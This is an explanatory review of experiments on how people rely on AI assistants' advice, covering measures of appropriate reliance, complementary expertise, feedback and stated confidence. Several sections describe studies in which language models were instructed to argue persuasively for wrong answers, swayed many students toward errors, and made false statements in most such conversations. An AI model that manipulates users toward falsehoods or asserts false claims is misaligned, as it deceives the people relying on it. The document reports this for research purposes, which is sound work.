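# How an AI assistant's wording conveys its expertise and changes how much people rely on it

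## Trust, reliance and how calibration is measured

An AI assistant's expertise, meaning its accuracy on a given kind of question, varies a good deal from one kind to the next. People often cannot check its answers and have only the wording to go on. The assistant usually gives reasons for its answer, which it may state confidently or hesitantly, and may present as facts (embracing language) or as its own beliefs (distancing language). Researchers have run experiments to test whether such differences change how much people follow the advice, and whether people end up with more correct answers.

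*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a problem like this one. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day. On which day is it half as large as it will be on day 10, day 5 or day 9? Suppose someone picks day 9, and an assistant then argues fluently for day 5. The person has to decide whether the assistant has noticed something they missed. Here they can work it out, because the starter goes from half size to full size in one day, so day 9 is right. Day 5 is hard to defend, and language models instructed to defend it conceded in 54% of their conversations. Many questions can't be checked so easily. Across the 30 problems, on physics, probability, logic and general facts, people without help averaged 47% correct, slightly worse than a coin toss.

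### The advice-taking experiment

Most experiments on this subject follow a design that psychologists first used to study advice between people, under the name of the judge-advisor system:

1. The participant answers a question alone, often with a rating of confidence.
2. The assistant gives its answer, with an explanation or without one.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the old one.
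4. In some experiments the participant then learns the correct answer. This is feedback.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that in 20 of them people gave a first answer before seeing the advice. The first answer shows what the person would have decided alone. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may cling to an answer they have already committed to, and that outside the laboratory they often see the advice before forming their own view.

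In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, right or wrong. After each conversation, the student answered again and received feedback. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's first answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. Students switched to the model's answer in 76% of the cases where it was right and 82% of the cases where it was wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. An everyday assistant might well produce less switching, because the students' average confidence in their first answers was only 21%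 and the model was instructed to persuade them.

The design suits conversation less well than one-line predictions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model may argue for both options or be partly right, and that its influence can build up over many turns. Jones and colleagues avoided some of these problems by letting people talk freely and then making them choose between two answers.

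### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behavior that they can observe directly in an experiment.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect what people do, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

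How much people say they rely on a system is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was .425, which means the questionnaire accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A finding that people rate a confident assistant as more trustworthy is therefore weak evidence about whether they will follow its recommendations, and even weaker evidence about whether they will do so when they should.

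### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A person with perfectly calibrated reliance would follow the assistant whenever it is right and never when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates to measure how close people come to this ideal, and about ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis use them.

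**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person was wrong, the assistant was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the assistant was right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person was right, the assistant was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the assistant was wrong

Both rates range from 0 to 1 and exclude cases where the person and the assistant first gave the same answer. If the person keeps that answer, we can't tell whether they relied on the assistant or on themselves. If they change it, "reliance" seems the wrong word.

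In the final conversations in the study by Jones and colleagues, students who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 76% of cases (a RAIR of 0.76), while students who started out right kept their answer in only 18% (an RSR of 0.18). Of every 100 students, about 49 started out wrong, and 37 of them switched to the right answer. The other 51 started out right, and 9 of them kept their answer. That makes 46 correct answers, which matches the reported 47% apart from rounding.

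Discernment is the share of correct advice a person follows minus the share of incorrect advice they follow. In a two-option task, if we count only cases where the advice differs from the person's initial answer, discernment equals RAIR + RSR − 1. Someone who never changes their answer has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, so their discernment is 0.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily one rate can mislead. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. One group also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction. Without highlights, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. An RSR of 72% means that people followed 28% of the wrong advice, barely less than the 30% of right advice they followed. They seem to have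 been reluctant to switch at all, which makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that the high RSR was a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

With highlights, people followed 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong, so discernment rose from about 1 point to about 8. The rise in RAIR was only just significant, but the accuracy results are consistent with it. People who saw highlights gained 2.5 points over their own first answers, while the others lost 1.6. Because the advice was right only half the time, following more of it indiscriminately could not have produced that gain. Average trust was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale, so a study that measured only trust would have found no effect.

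### What an agreement rate hides

Many studies report a simpler measure, such as how often the final answer matches the assistant's. This agreement rate includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. The rate at which people switch to the assistant's answer excludes those cases, but neither rate shows whether the advice was right. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who accept the assistant's answers equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right on seven questions out of ten, and a person accepts seven of its answers. The person scores 100% if they accept the seven right answers and override the three wrong ones, but 40% if the seven they accept include all three wrong ones.

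The same thing happens when only disagreements count. Suppose a person and an assistant disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the assistant is right on 60. The person is then right on the other 40.

| What the person does | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half of the advice, right or wrong | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 | 50 |
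| Follows 60% of it, right or wrong | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 | 52 |
| Follows 70% of right and 30% of wrong advice | 42 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 54 | 70 |
| Follows all of it | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 | 60 |

If more confident wording moves a person from the first row to the second, their reliance rises by ten points and they get two more answers right. The person in the third row follows the assistant less often than the person in the second but gets 18 more answers right.

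A person who follows the same share *f* of right and wrong advice gets 60 × *f* correct answers by following right advice and 40 × (1 − *f*) by refusing wrong advice, for a total of 40 + 20 × *f*. The highest possible total is 60, which the person reaches by following all the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that people who cannot tell right from wrong advice will, on average, do no better than the assistant alone, however much they rely on it.

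This matters because people are usually paired with an assistant to achieve complementary team performance, meaning the two together are more accurate than either alone. In the table, the person alone would score 40 and the assistant alone 60, so only the third row qualifies. Wording that raises or lowers reliance on all answers equally cannot produce this result.

The possible gain depends on whether the user and the assistant make different mistakes, which is most likely when the assistant is accurate where the user is weak (complementary expertise). Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate this with 25 decisions, of which the assistant gets 13 wrong and the person 15. Both are wrong on only 5, so a pair that always chose the right answer when either had it would make 5 errors instead of the assistant's 13. Complementary team performance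 is still a modest standard in one respect. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) observe in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it is purely relative, so a poor judge with a poor assistant can meet it by performing less badly together than either does alone.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that, in the existing literature, explanations rarely lead to complementary performance and often make reliance less appropriate. In an experiment with 274 participants, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found that explanations containing examples seemed to make the system easier to understand but were also associated with more reliance on its incorrect advice.

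A measure of appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a summary measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discernment. Following both kinds of advice more often will raise such a score whenever the assistant is right in most of the disagreements, as happens between the first and second rows of the table.

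### Comparison with a rational user

All of these measures count every acceptance of a wrong answer as a fault, even if the person couldn't have known it was wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose the user knows that the assistant is right in 60% of disagreements, but nothing in the 100 questions hints at which of its answers are wrong. A rational user would then follow the assistant every time and get 60 answers right, the best available result. The usual scoring would count the other 40 as overreliance.

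They instead ask what a rational user could have achieved with the same information. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the assistant when it disagrees with the person's own answer. They then calculate two reference scores. The baseline is the score from always following the assistant or never following it, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of a rational user who chooses, in each case, the answer more likely to be right given all the information shown. The difference between them is the most that combining person and assistant could add.

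Guo and colleagues give two reasons why real people fall short of the benchmark. People may follow the assistant too often or too seldom (reliance loss), and they may follow it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). To separate the two, the researchers calculate what a rational user would score if they had to follow the assistant exactly as often as the real person did.

For the person who scored 70, the baseline is 60, and the benchmark is 100 if we assume, generously, that the information settles every question. This person followed the assistant 54 times. A rational user who also followed it 54 times would accept 54 of the 60 right answers and reject all 40 wrong ones, scoring 94. Of the 40 points between baseline and benchmark, the person therefore loses 6 by relying too little and 24 by misjudging which answers to follow.

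The distinction changed how at least one well-known result is interpreted. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, found no benefit, and suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the assistant. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it more than was optimal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting its answers in the wrong cases. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the assistant was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' judgements as well, so the study had little chance of finding complementary team performance.

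The benchmark is harder to calculate than a simple rate because every exam question or hotel review is a little different. Treating each as its own category makes the rational user look all-knowing, so Guo and colleagues treat that result as an upper limit and group similar cases to get a lower one.

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as derived from the question and the assistant's answer, so a rational user who already has both learns nothing new from it. Real people extract much less from a question than they could, and a good explanation might help them notice what they missed. Wording could help even a rational user if it added information that the question and answer lack, for instance if the assistant hedged more often when its answer was wrong.

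## Assistants whose expertise overlaps with or complements the user's

An assistant's expertise complements the user's when the assistant is strong exactly where the user is weak, and overlaps with it when both are accurate on the same kinds of question and weak on the same kinds. These are the two ends of a scale, and most real pairs probably fall in between.

An assistant's overall accuracy doesn't show where it falls on this scale. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, A to D, and every question has two possible answers. The user gets 90% right on A and B but only 50% on C and D, no better than guessing, and so scores 70% overall. Each of the three assistants below also scores 70%. The last column gives the score of a user who knows whether they or the assistant is better on each kind of question and always uses the better one's answer.

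| | A | B | C | D | Alone | Better of the two on each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | |
| Overlapping assistant | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Partly complementary assistant | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Fully complementary assistant | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |

The last assistant adds 20 points only if the user follows it on the right questions. A user who followed it on every question, or on a random half of them, would still score 70%.

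If the user and the complementary assistant make their mistakes independently, the user is right in nine out of ten disagreements on A or B, and the assistant is right in nine out of ten on C or D. A user who follows the assistant only on C and D therefore accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice, a discernment of 80 points. With the overlapping assistant, each is right in half of the disagreements on every kind of question, so knowing the kind doesn't help the user decide whose answer to follow.

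An overlapping assistant can still help, because two judges who are both 50% accurate on C will often get different questions right. A pair that always picked the right answer when either had it would score 87% with the overlapping assistant and 95% with the complementary one. But the user would need some other clue to which answer was right in each case, such as their own hesitation, a flaw in the assistant's reasoning or the way it words its answer.

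### The shape-identification experiment

Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022), in *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, tested whether people can work out where an assistant is an expert. Participants identified the category of a shape. Each round followed the usual order of first answer, advice and final answer. A feedback screen then showed whether the participant's decision and the assistant's guess were correct, along with any bonus points.

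Unfamiliar shapes suit this purpose because participants don't already know them. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) took the same approach to designing shapes for a later experiment. They drew closed figures with smooth curves and defined the categories by features such as whether the border pattern matched the interior pattern. Colour, edge length and curvature varied at random, which made the categories harder to learn.

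Zhang and colleagues varied how the assistant's expertise related to the participant's. It ranged from completely overlapping to perfectly complementary, according to the Toyota Research Institute's *You Complete Me*, a summary of the same research. Participants could tell when the assistant was an expert and when it was not, even within a single task, and adjusted their reliance accordingly. They relied on it more and performed better as its expertise became more complementary.

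The adjustment within a task is the more informative result, because people must have learned something about where the assistant was reliable to follow it on some shapes and not on others. They might rely more on a complementary assistant overall simply because it has more to offer them, even if they are bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

However, feedback in every round helped participants a lot by letting them tally the assistant's successes, which people who ask an assistant for advice in everyday life can rarely do. The feedback may also have taught them the shapes. Pareek and colleagues left feedback out of their own experiment so that participants wouldn't learn the unfamiliar categories.

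Participants' trust in an assistant did not always rise with their reliance on it, possibly because they followed it on shapes they could not identify when they had no better basis for an answer. It is also hard to give a single trust rating to an assistant that is excellent on some shapes and poor on others.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the assistant needed to communicate its expertise better. In their first experiment, participants could learn where the assistant was an expert only from its record of right and wrong guesses. If the assistant worded its explanations differently within its area of expertise, participants might have this information from the first question, and their trust might come into line with their behaviour. The second experiment therefore added explanations in embracing or distancing language.

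### Two assistants with the same error rate

Hemmer and colleagues traced complementarity to two sources and ran an experiment on each. A person and an AI system may have different information, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient and the system has only the scan. Or they may process the same information differently, which the researchers call capability asymmetry.

In the first, 101 people estimated house prices with the help of a model that used only tabular data. Some of them also saw a photograph of each house. Working alone, people with photographs were off by $200,510 on average, and people without them were off by $251,282. After they saw the model's estimate, their average errors fell to $148,009 with photographs and $160,095 without. The model alone was off by $163,080, and only the group with photographs beat it by a statistically significant margin.

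The second experiment is closer to the four-category example. The researchers trained two image classifiers, one in the ordinary way and the other also on people's guesses, so that it would concentrate on images people find hard. 144 participants each sorted 15 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog or airplane, with help from one of the classifiers. They answered before and after seeing the classifier's answer, which came without an explanation or confidence score, and they received no feedback. Each classifier was wrong on four of the 15 pictures, but not the same four.

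The results below are per 100 images. The two figures for "only the person wrong" and the rates at which people switched to the right answer are derived from the totals that Hemmer and colleagues report. The switching rates are approximate because they ignore cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong at first and the person then found the right answer.

| | Ordinary classifier | Complementary classifier |
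|---|---|---|
| Both wrong at first | 20.3 | 1.9 |
| Only the classifier wrong | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Only the person wrong | 9.7 | 27.7 |
| Right answer kept when only the classifier was wrong | 58% | 89% |
| Right answer adopted when only the person was wrong | about 82% | about 64% |
| Wrong final answers | 24.7 | 14.6 |

Both pairings achieved complementary team performance, with fewer errors than people alone (about 30% of images) or either classifier alone (26.7%). The ordinary classifier left little room for improvement, because three-quarters of its mistakes were on images that the person also got wrong. The complementary classifier made mistakes that people could catch, and they caught nearly nine in ten, even without feedback. Those mistakes were presumably easy to spot, as when a classifier labels a clear image of a dog an airplane.

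The two classifiers had equal error rates only on the 15 images that the researchers selected for the experiment. On the full test set, the complementary classifier was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. A developer who trained an assistant this way might have to accept lower accuracy in exchange for more useful mistakes.

How much a person can improve on an AI's answers also depends on the task. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, compared the LSAT questions with a set of beer reviews and a set of Amazon book reviews. The AI made mistakes on some LSAT questions and beer reviews that people found easy. The book reviews had fewer of these, so people had less room to improve on the AI's answers.

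### The user's skill and the assistant's mistakes

A developer can often change which mistakes a system makes without retraining it, for instance by changing the level of confidence required to raise an alarm. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied how such tuning affected 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Without help, these players recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones.

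The researchers simulated three assistants, all 75% accurate. The first missed stalls and wrongly flagged flowing vessels in equal numbers. The second rarely raised a false alarm but missed 45% of the stalls. The third missed only 5% of the stalls but wrongly flagged 45% of the flowing vessels. It complemented the players, who were good at recognising normal flow. Each player judged 40 videos alone, practised on 40 with one of the assistants and with feedback, and then judged 40 more with the assistant but no feedback.

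| Assistant | Right when it answered "flowing" | Right when it answered "stalled" | Right advice players agreed with | Wrong advice players agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 77% | 44% |
| Few false alarms | 68% | 92% | 80% | 52% |
| Few missed stalls | 92% | 68% | 80% | 32% |

Players in all three groups agreed with about the same share of the right advice, but they rejected more of the wrong advice from the assistant that missed few stalls. They therefore agreed with that assistant least often overall, 68% of the time.

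Across all players, though, the tuning made no significant difference to accuracy. It mattered for the 33 players of middling skill, whose accuracy without help was close to the assistant's. The eight of them who used the assistant that missed few stalls improved from 70% to 80%, and six did better than the assistant itself, but eight players is a very small sample. Those who used the other two assistants gained about four points, which could have been chance.

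The players' skill mattered more than the assistant's tuning. The weakest players' scores rose from 51% to 67% with the assistant, but they would have scored 75% by copying it every time. They agreed with 77% of its right advice and 64% of its wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. The nine best players agreed with 91% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong, but they scored 88% with or without the assistant.

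Most players couldn't say what kind of mistakes their assistant made. After the last stage, 33 of the 52 who answered thought it made equal numbers of both kinds, and the share was no lower among those whose assistant made nine mistakes of one kind for every one of the other. This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that people can tell where an assistant is an expert. Both experiments included feedback, so feedback can't fully explain the difference. It may also matter that Stall Catchers players had only ten mistakes to learn from during practice, in videos that were hard to judge.

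People may not need an accurate picture of the assistant to benefit from it. The strategy players mentioned most often was to follow the assistant when they felt unsure. Of the middling players who did this, all four with the complementary assistant ended up more accurate than it was, while four of the five with the balanced assistant got worse. These numbers are again tiny, but the mechanism is plausible. If people feel unsure where the assistant is strong, following it when unsure has much the same effect as knowing its strengths, though this works badly for people who are confidently wrong.

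### Whether a complementary assistant loses the user's trust

An assistant that complements its user will often be wrong about things the user knows well. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people who see such mistakes lose trust in the assistant and then ignore it on the questions where they need it. An assistant that agrees with its user keeps their trust but adds little and may reinforce their errors.

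They turn this into a simple model of behaviour. A user who feels confident keeps their own answer. A user who feels unsure follows the assistant with probability *r*, where

***r* = 1 − the share of the user's confident answers that the assistant contradicts**

In the four-category example, suppose the user is confident on A and B and unsure on C and D. The complementary assistant is 50% accurate on A and B, so it contradicts half of the user's confident answers, and *r* is 0.5. On C and D the user then follows it only half the time and gets 70% right instead of 90%. The user's overall accuracy is 80%, so they get only half of the possible gain.

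As a remedy, Amin and colleagues propose training two models and switching between them. The aligned model is trained to imitate the user's judgements where the user is confident, and the complementary model is trained to be right where the user is unsure. If the switch worked perfectly in the example, the assistant would repeat the user's answers on A and B, *r* would rise to 1, and the user would follow it every time on C and D and score 90%. The system can't observe the user's confidence directly, so it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident in its own prediction. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, this shortcut does almost as well as knowing the user's confidence.

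The test used pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. A simulated user, based on data from real people, scored 65.1% alone and 69.1% with a standard model. The user scored 60.7% with only an aligned model and 70.0% with only a complementary one. The score was 70.9% with a single model trained to maximise the joint score, and 75.1% with the switching system.

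The user in these tests was simulated using the equation above, so the results show what would happen if trust worked that way but are not evidence that it does. The switching system scored 82.6% alone and 75.1% with the user, so the user made it 7.5 points worse. The complementary model scored 61.0% alone and 70.0% with the user, so it was the only one of the two to achieve complementary team performance.

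The equation also assumes that users form a single level of trust from the questions they are sure about and apply it to all the others, whereas participants in the shape experiment managed to trust the assistant more on some questions than on others. A user who has learned that the assistant is poor on A and B but excellent on C and D has no reason to ignore it on C and D. The assumption is more realistic when users get no feedback, since Pareek and colleagues found that people then judge an assistant's answers on unfamiliar material partly by how it has just done on familiar material.

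The image experiment by Hemmer and colleagues offers some evidence from real users. Participants saw the complementary classifier fail on easy pictures. When it was right and they were wrong, they accepted its answer about 64% of the time, compared with about 82% for the ordinary classifier. This is consistent with the objection, although the two rates come from different sets of pictures. The people with the complementary classifier still made 41% fewer mistakes.

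## How people learn whether an assistant is an expert

A user has three kinds of evidence about an assistant's expertise. The first is its track record, if the user can find out which of its answers were right. The second is the advice itself, since a bad argument can reveal that an answer is wrong. The third is what the user already expects, often from using the same assistant for something else. In the shape experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants could learn the assistant's track record because they received feedback after every round. Other researchers have since removed the feedback or varied the assistant's record to see how people judge expertise with less evidence.

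### Track records with and without feedback

In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues used the fifth conversation to test what students had learned about the assistant from the first four. For those four, the researchers picked questions that the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant argued for the right answer all four times in one group, twice in another, and never in a third. Students in the third group could therefore see from the feedback that the assistant had disputed their two correct answers and endorsed their two mistakes.

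In the fifth conversation, students ended up with the assistant's answer in 95% of cases if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had never been right. They had clearly learned something from its record, but 61% is high for an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, even allowing for the students' uncertainty about their own answers. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

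Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 128 other students and no feedback. The assistant's record no longer made any difference, and the three rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

Perhaps these students knew too little about the fifth question to resist anyone's argument. The third experiment, with 420 students, therefore used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students received feedback. They also randomly chose which students talked to the assistant and which saw only a static one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

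Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer after talking to a previously helpful assistant, compared with 21% after talking to a previously unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% did so with the helpful assistant and 48% with the unhelpful one. That 10-point difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that people prefer bad advisers. The difference between these results and those of the students who received feedback is much too large to be chance.

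The fourth experiment compared a newer language model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited adults online, assigned some of them to persuade others, and gave feedback to everyone who received advice. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the model and 65% of the time when it was a human. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth round of each experiment.

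| Adviser in the fifth round | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Model, student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Model, student sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Model, student sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
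| Static hint, student sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Static hint, student sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Model, person fairly sure (experiment 4) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Human, person fairly sure (experiment 4) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Static hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but when people got feedback, the hints' track record still affected how persuasive they were. Jones and colleagues found no reliable sign that a good record helped a talking assistant more than a hint, at least in how often people switched. The simplest explanation is that people learn that a source is usually right in much the same way whether or not it talks to them.

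The results for human advisers fit that explanation less well. A human adviser who had always been right was barely more persuasive than one who had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans' explanations weakened the effect of their record. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One said, for example, that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Another possibility is that people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so give more weight to its past performance.

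People also seem to rely heavily on an assistant at first, then rely on it less when they see it fail. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the model had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which wasn't a significant increase. People may therefore rely on a new assistant nearly as much as on a proven one, and the main effect of feedback is to reduce reliance on an assistant that doesn't deserve it.

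Students learned from the assistant's record how much to rely on it, but this did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones when its accuracy changed. In the first experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was about equally likely to be right or wrong, whatever it had done before. Students whose assistant had always been right followed its fifth answer in 15 of the 16 cases where it was right and in 23 of the 24 where it was wrong. Nothing in the record could have warned them of the change.

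### Learning what stated confidence is worth

Feedback can also teach people how to interpret an assistant's confidence, which is a more useful lesson because it applies to individual answers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common in a brief animation. The AI gave its confidence as a percentage, and participants learned after each of 50 rounds whether the AI was right. The colours were actually equally common, so the percentage was the only useful clue.

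People used one of four versions of an AI that was right half the time. Its stated confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed, meaning that it was more often right when it claimed to be less sure. With the first three versions, people's judgements went from 55–62% correct in the first ten rounds to 86–88% in the last ten. People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but by the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

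Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

**log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence**

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Here *b* represents baseline trust, and *w* represents how strongly the person responds to changes in stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. Someone with these average values would at first take "60% confident" to mean about a 70% chance of being right, but only about 32% by the end. They would take "90% confident" to mean about 86% at first and nearly 99% by the end. So people learned to discount the AI's moderately confident claims while still taking its most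 confident ones seriously.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other versions. People can apparently adjust to an assistant that exaggerates, but many can't learn to treat confidence as a warning sign. The experiment was also an easy setting for learning. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the percentages alone, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

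### Clues in the advice itself

Even without feedback, a user might notice that an argument is bad. If so, an assistant should persuade people more often when its answer is true than when it is false. Jones and colleagues call this difference a truth advantage. When the assistant disagrees with the user, this advantage is the same as discernment.

The evidence for it is limited. The first two experiments found no truth advantage in the fifth conversation, where students were unsure of their answers. In the fourth, people were more sure of their answers, and human advisers persuaded them 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The language model's rates were 78% and 63%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The gap between the human and model results could also be due to chance.

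Jones and colleagues then pooled data from all four experiments, using 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person and its past record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. People adopted the model's answer in 81% of cases when it was true and 71% when it was false. The researchers estimate that this gap was about 1 percentage point for someone who had been 50% confident beforehand and 17 points for someone who had been 90% confident.

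Most of this came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that the model would talk them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, greater confidence made much less difference. So the content of the advice mainly protects people who already know the answer, and they have the least need of an assistant. Confidence wasn't a very safe guide either, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. (The researchers had chosen the questions for being tricky.)

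The advantage also disappeared when people saw only a hint, which suggests that they detected falsehoods from the argument rather than from the implausibility of the answer. In a few conversations, the model revealed the falsehood by conceding. Without these conversations, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence became stronger. A language model might also argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which on these questions was usually the true one. If so, its arguments would not help people detect a mistake it had learned in training.

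The arguments did contain clues. When the model defended true answers, it used mathematics and general principles more often. When it defended false ones, it more often began by acknowledging the other person's view, with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but". It also made false statements in 94% of these conversations, compared with 7% of those in which it argued for the truth. But people can only use this clue if they know a statement is false, and someone who is unsure about the physics of a floating ice block can't easily tell a correct calculation from a bogus one.

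*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on prior knowledge. The researchers gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French passages. For each sentence, the person could accept the translation or spend points on a professional one. A question-answering system then tried to answer a question from the finished passage, and the person earned points if it succeeded. To do well, people needed a sense of where the machine translation was likely to fail.

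Participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at this over 16 passages, while those with only basic French struggled to improve and tended to order more translations than they needed. People quickly learned to distrust incomplete or unnatural sentences. They had much more trouble learning that the system was weaker on sport than on science, even though the researchers had told them every passage would be about one or the other. Users must notice this kind of pattern to benefit from complementary expertise. Each level of French had only 13 to 18 people, so the finer comparisons between levels are uncertain.

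In other experiments, people could sometimes learn about an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite one by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people guessed the dates of historical events with the help of an adviser's estimates. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 obviously doesn't know much history, and one who gives a range of 1100 to 2020 is admitting that they don't know the date. An estimate of 1778 might remind people of what they half know. A choice between two answers offers far fewer of these clues, and a fluent argument can make an odd answer sound reasonable.

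People may also judge an adviser by how confidently it agrees with them, as Pescetelli and Yeung found with human advisers. This works better the more often people are right when the adviser agrees with them. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by making each student wrong about half of the first four questions and having the assistant agree with the student on half. Everyday users might therefore learn a little more without feedback than these students did. But judging by agreement would lead them to underrate an assistant that knows what they don't.

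### Noticing errors and acting on them

Even when students noticed that an assistant was unreliable, they didn't always rely on it less. In the second experiment, without feedback, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 3.0 to the assistant that had always been right and 4.0 to each of the other two. Yet all three were equally persuasive in the fifth conversation. In the third experiment, students without feedback resisted many of the unhelpful assistant's false claims in the first four conversations, but then gave in to it as often as others gave in to the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was a bad adviser.

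Students were also poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. The cause was always an instruction to argue for a wrong answer, since the model could have answered the questions correctly if asked to. After the first experiment, however, students rated honest errors almost as likely as such instructions. For the assistant that was never right, the average ratings were 5.7 out of 7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructions. Both ratings were lower for the better assistants, but they remained almost equal.

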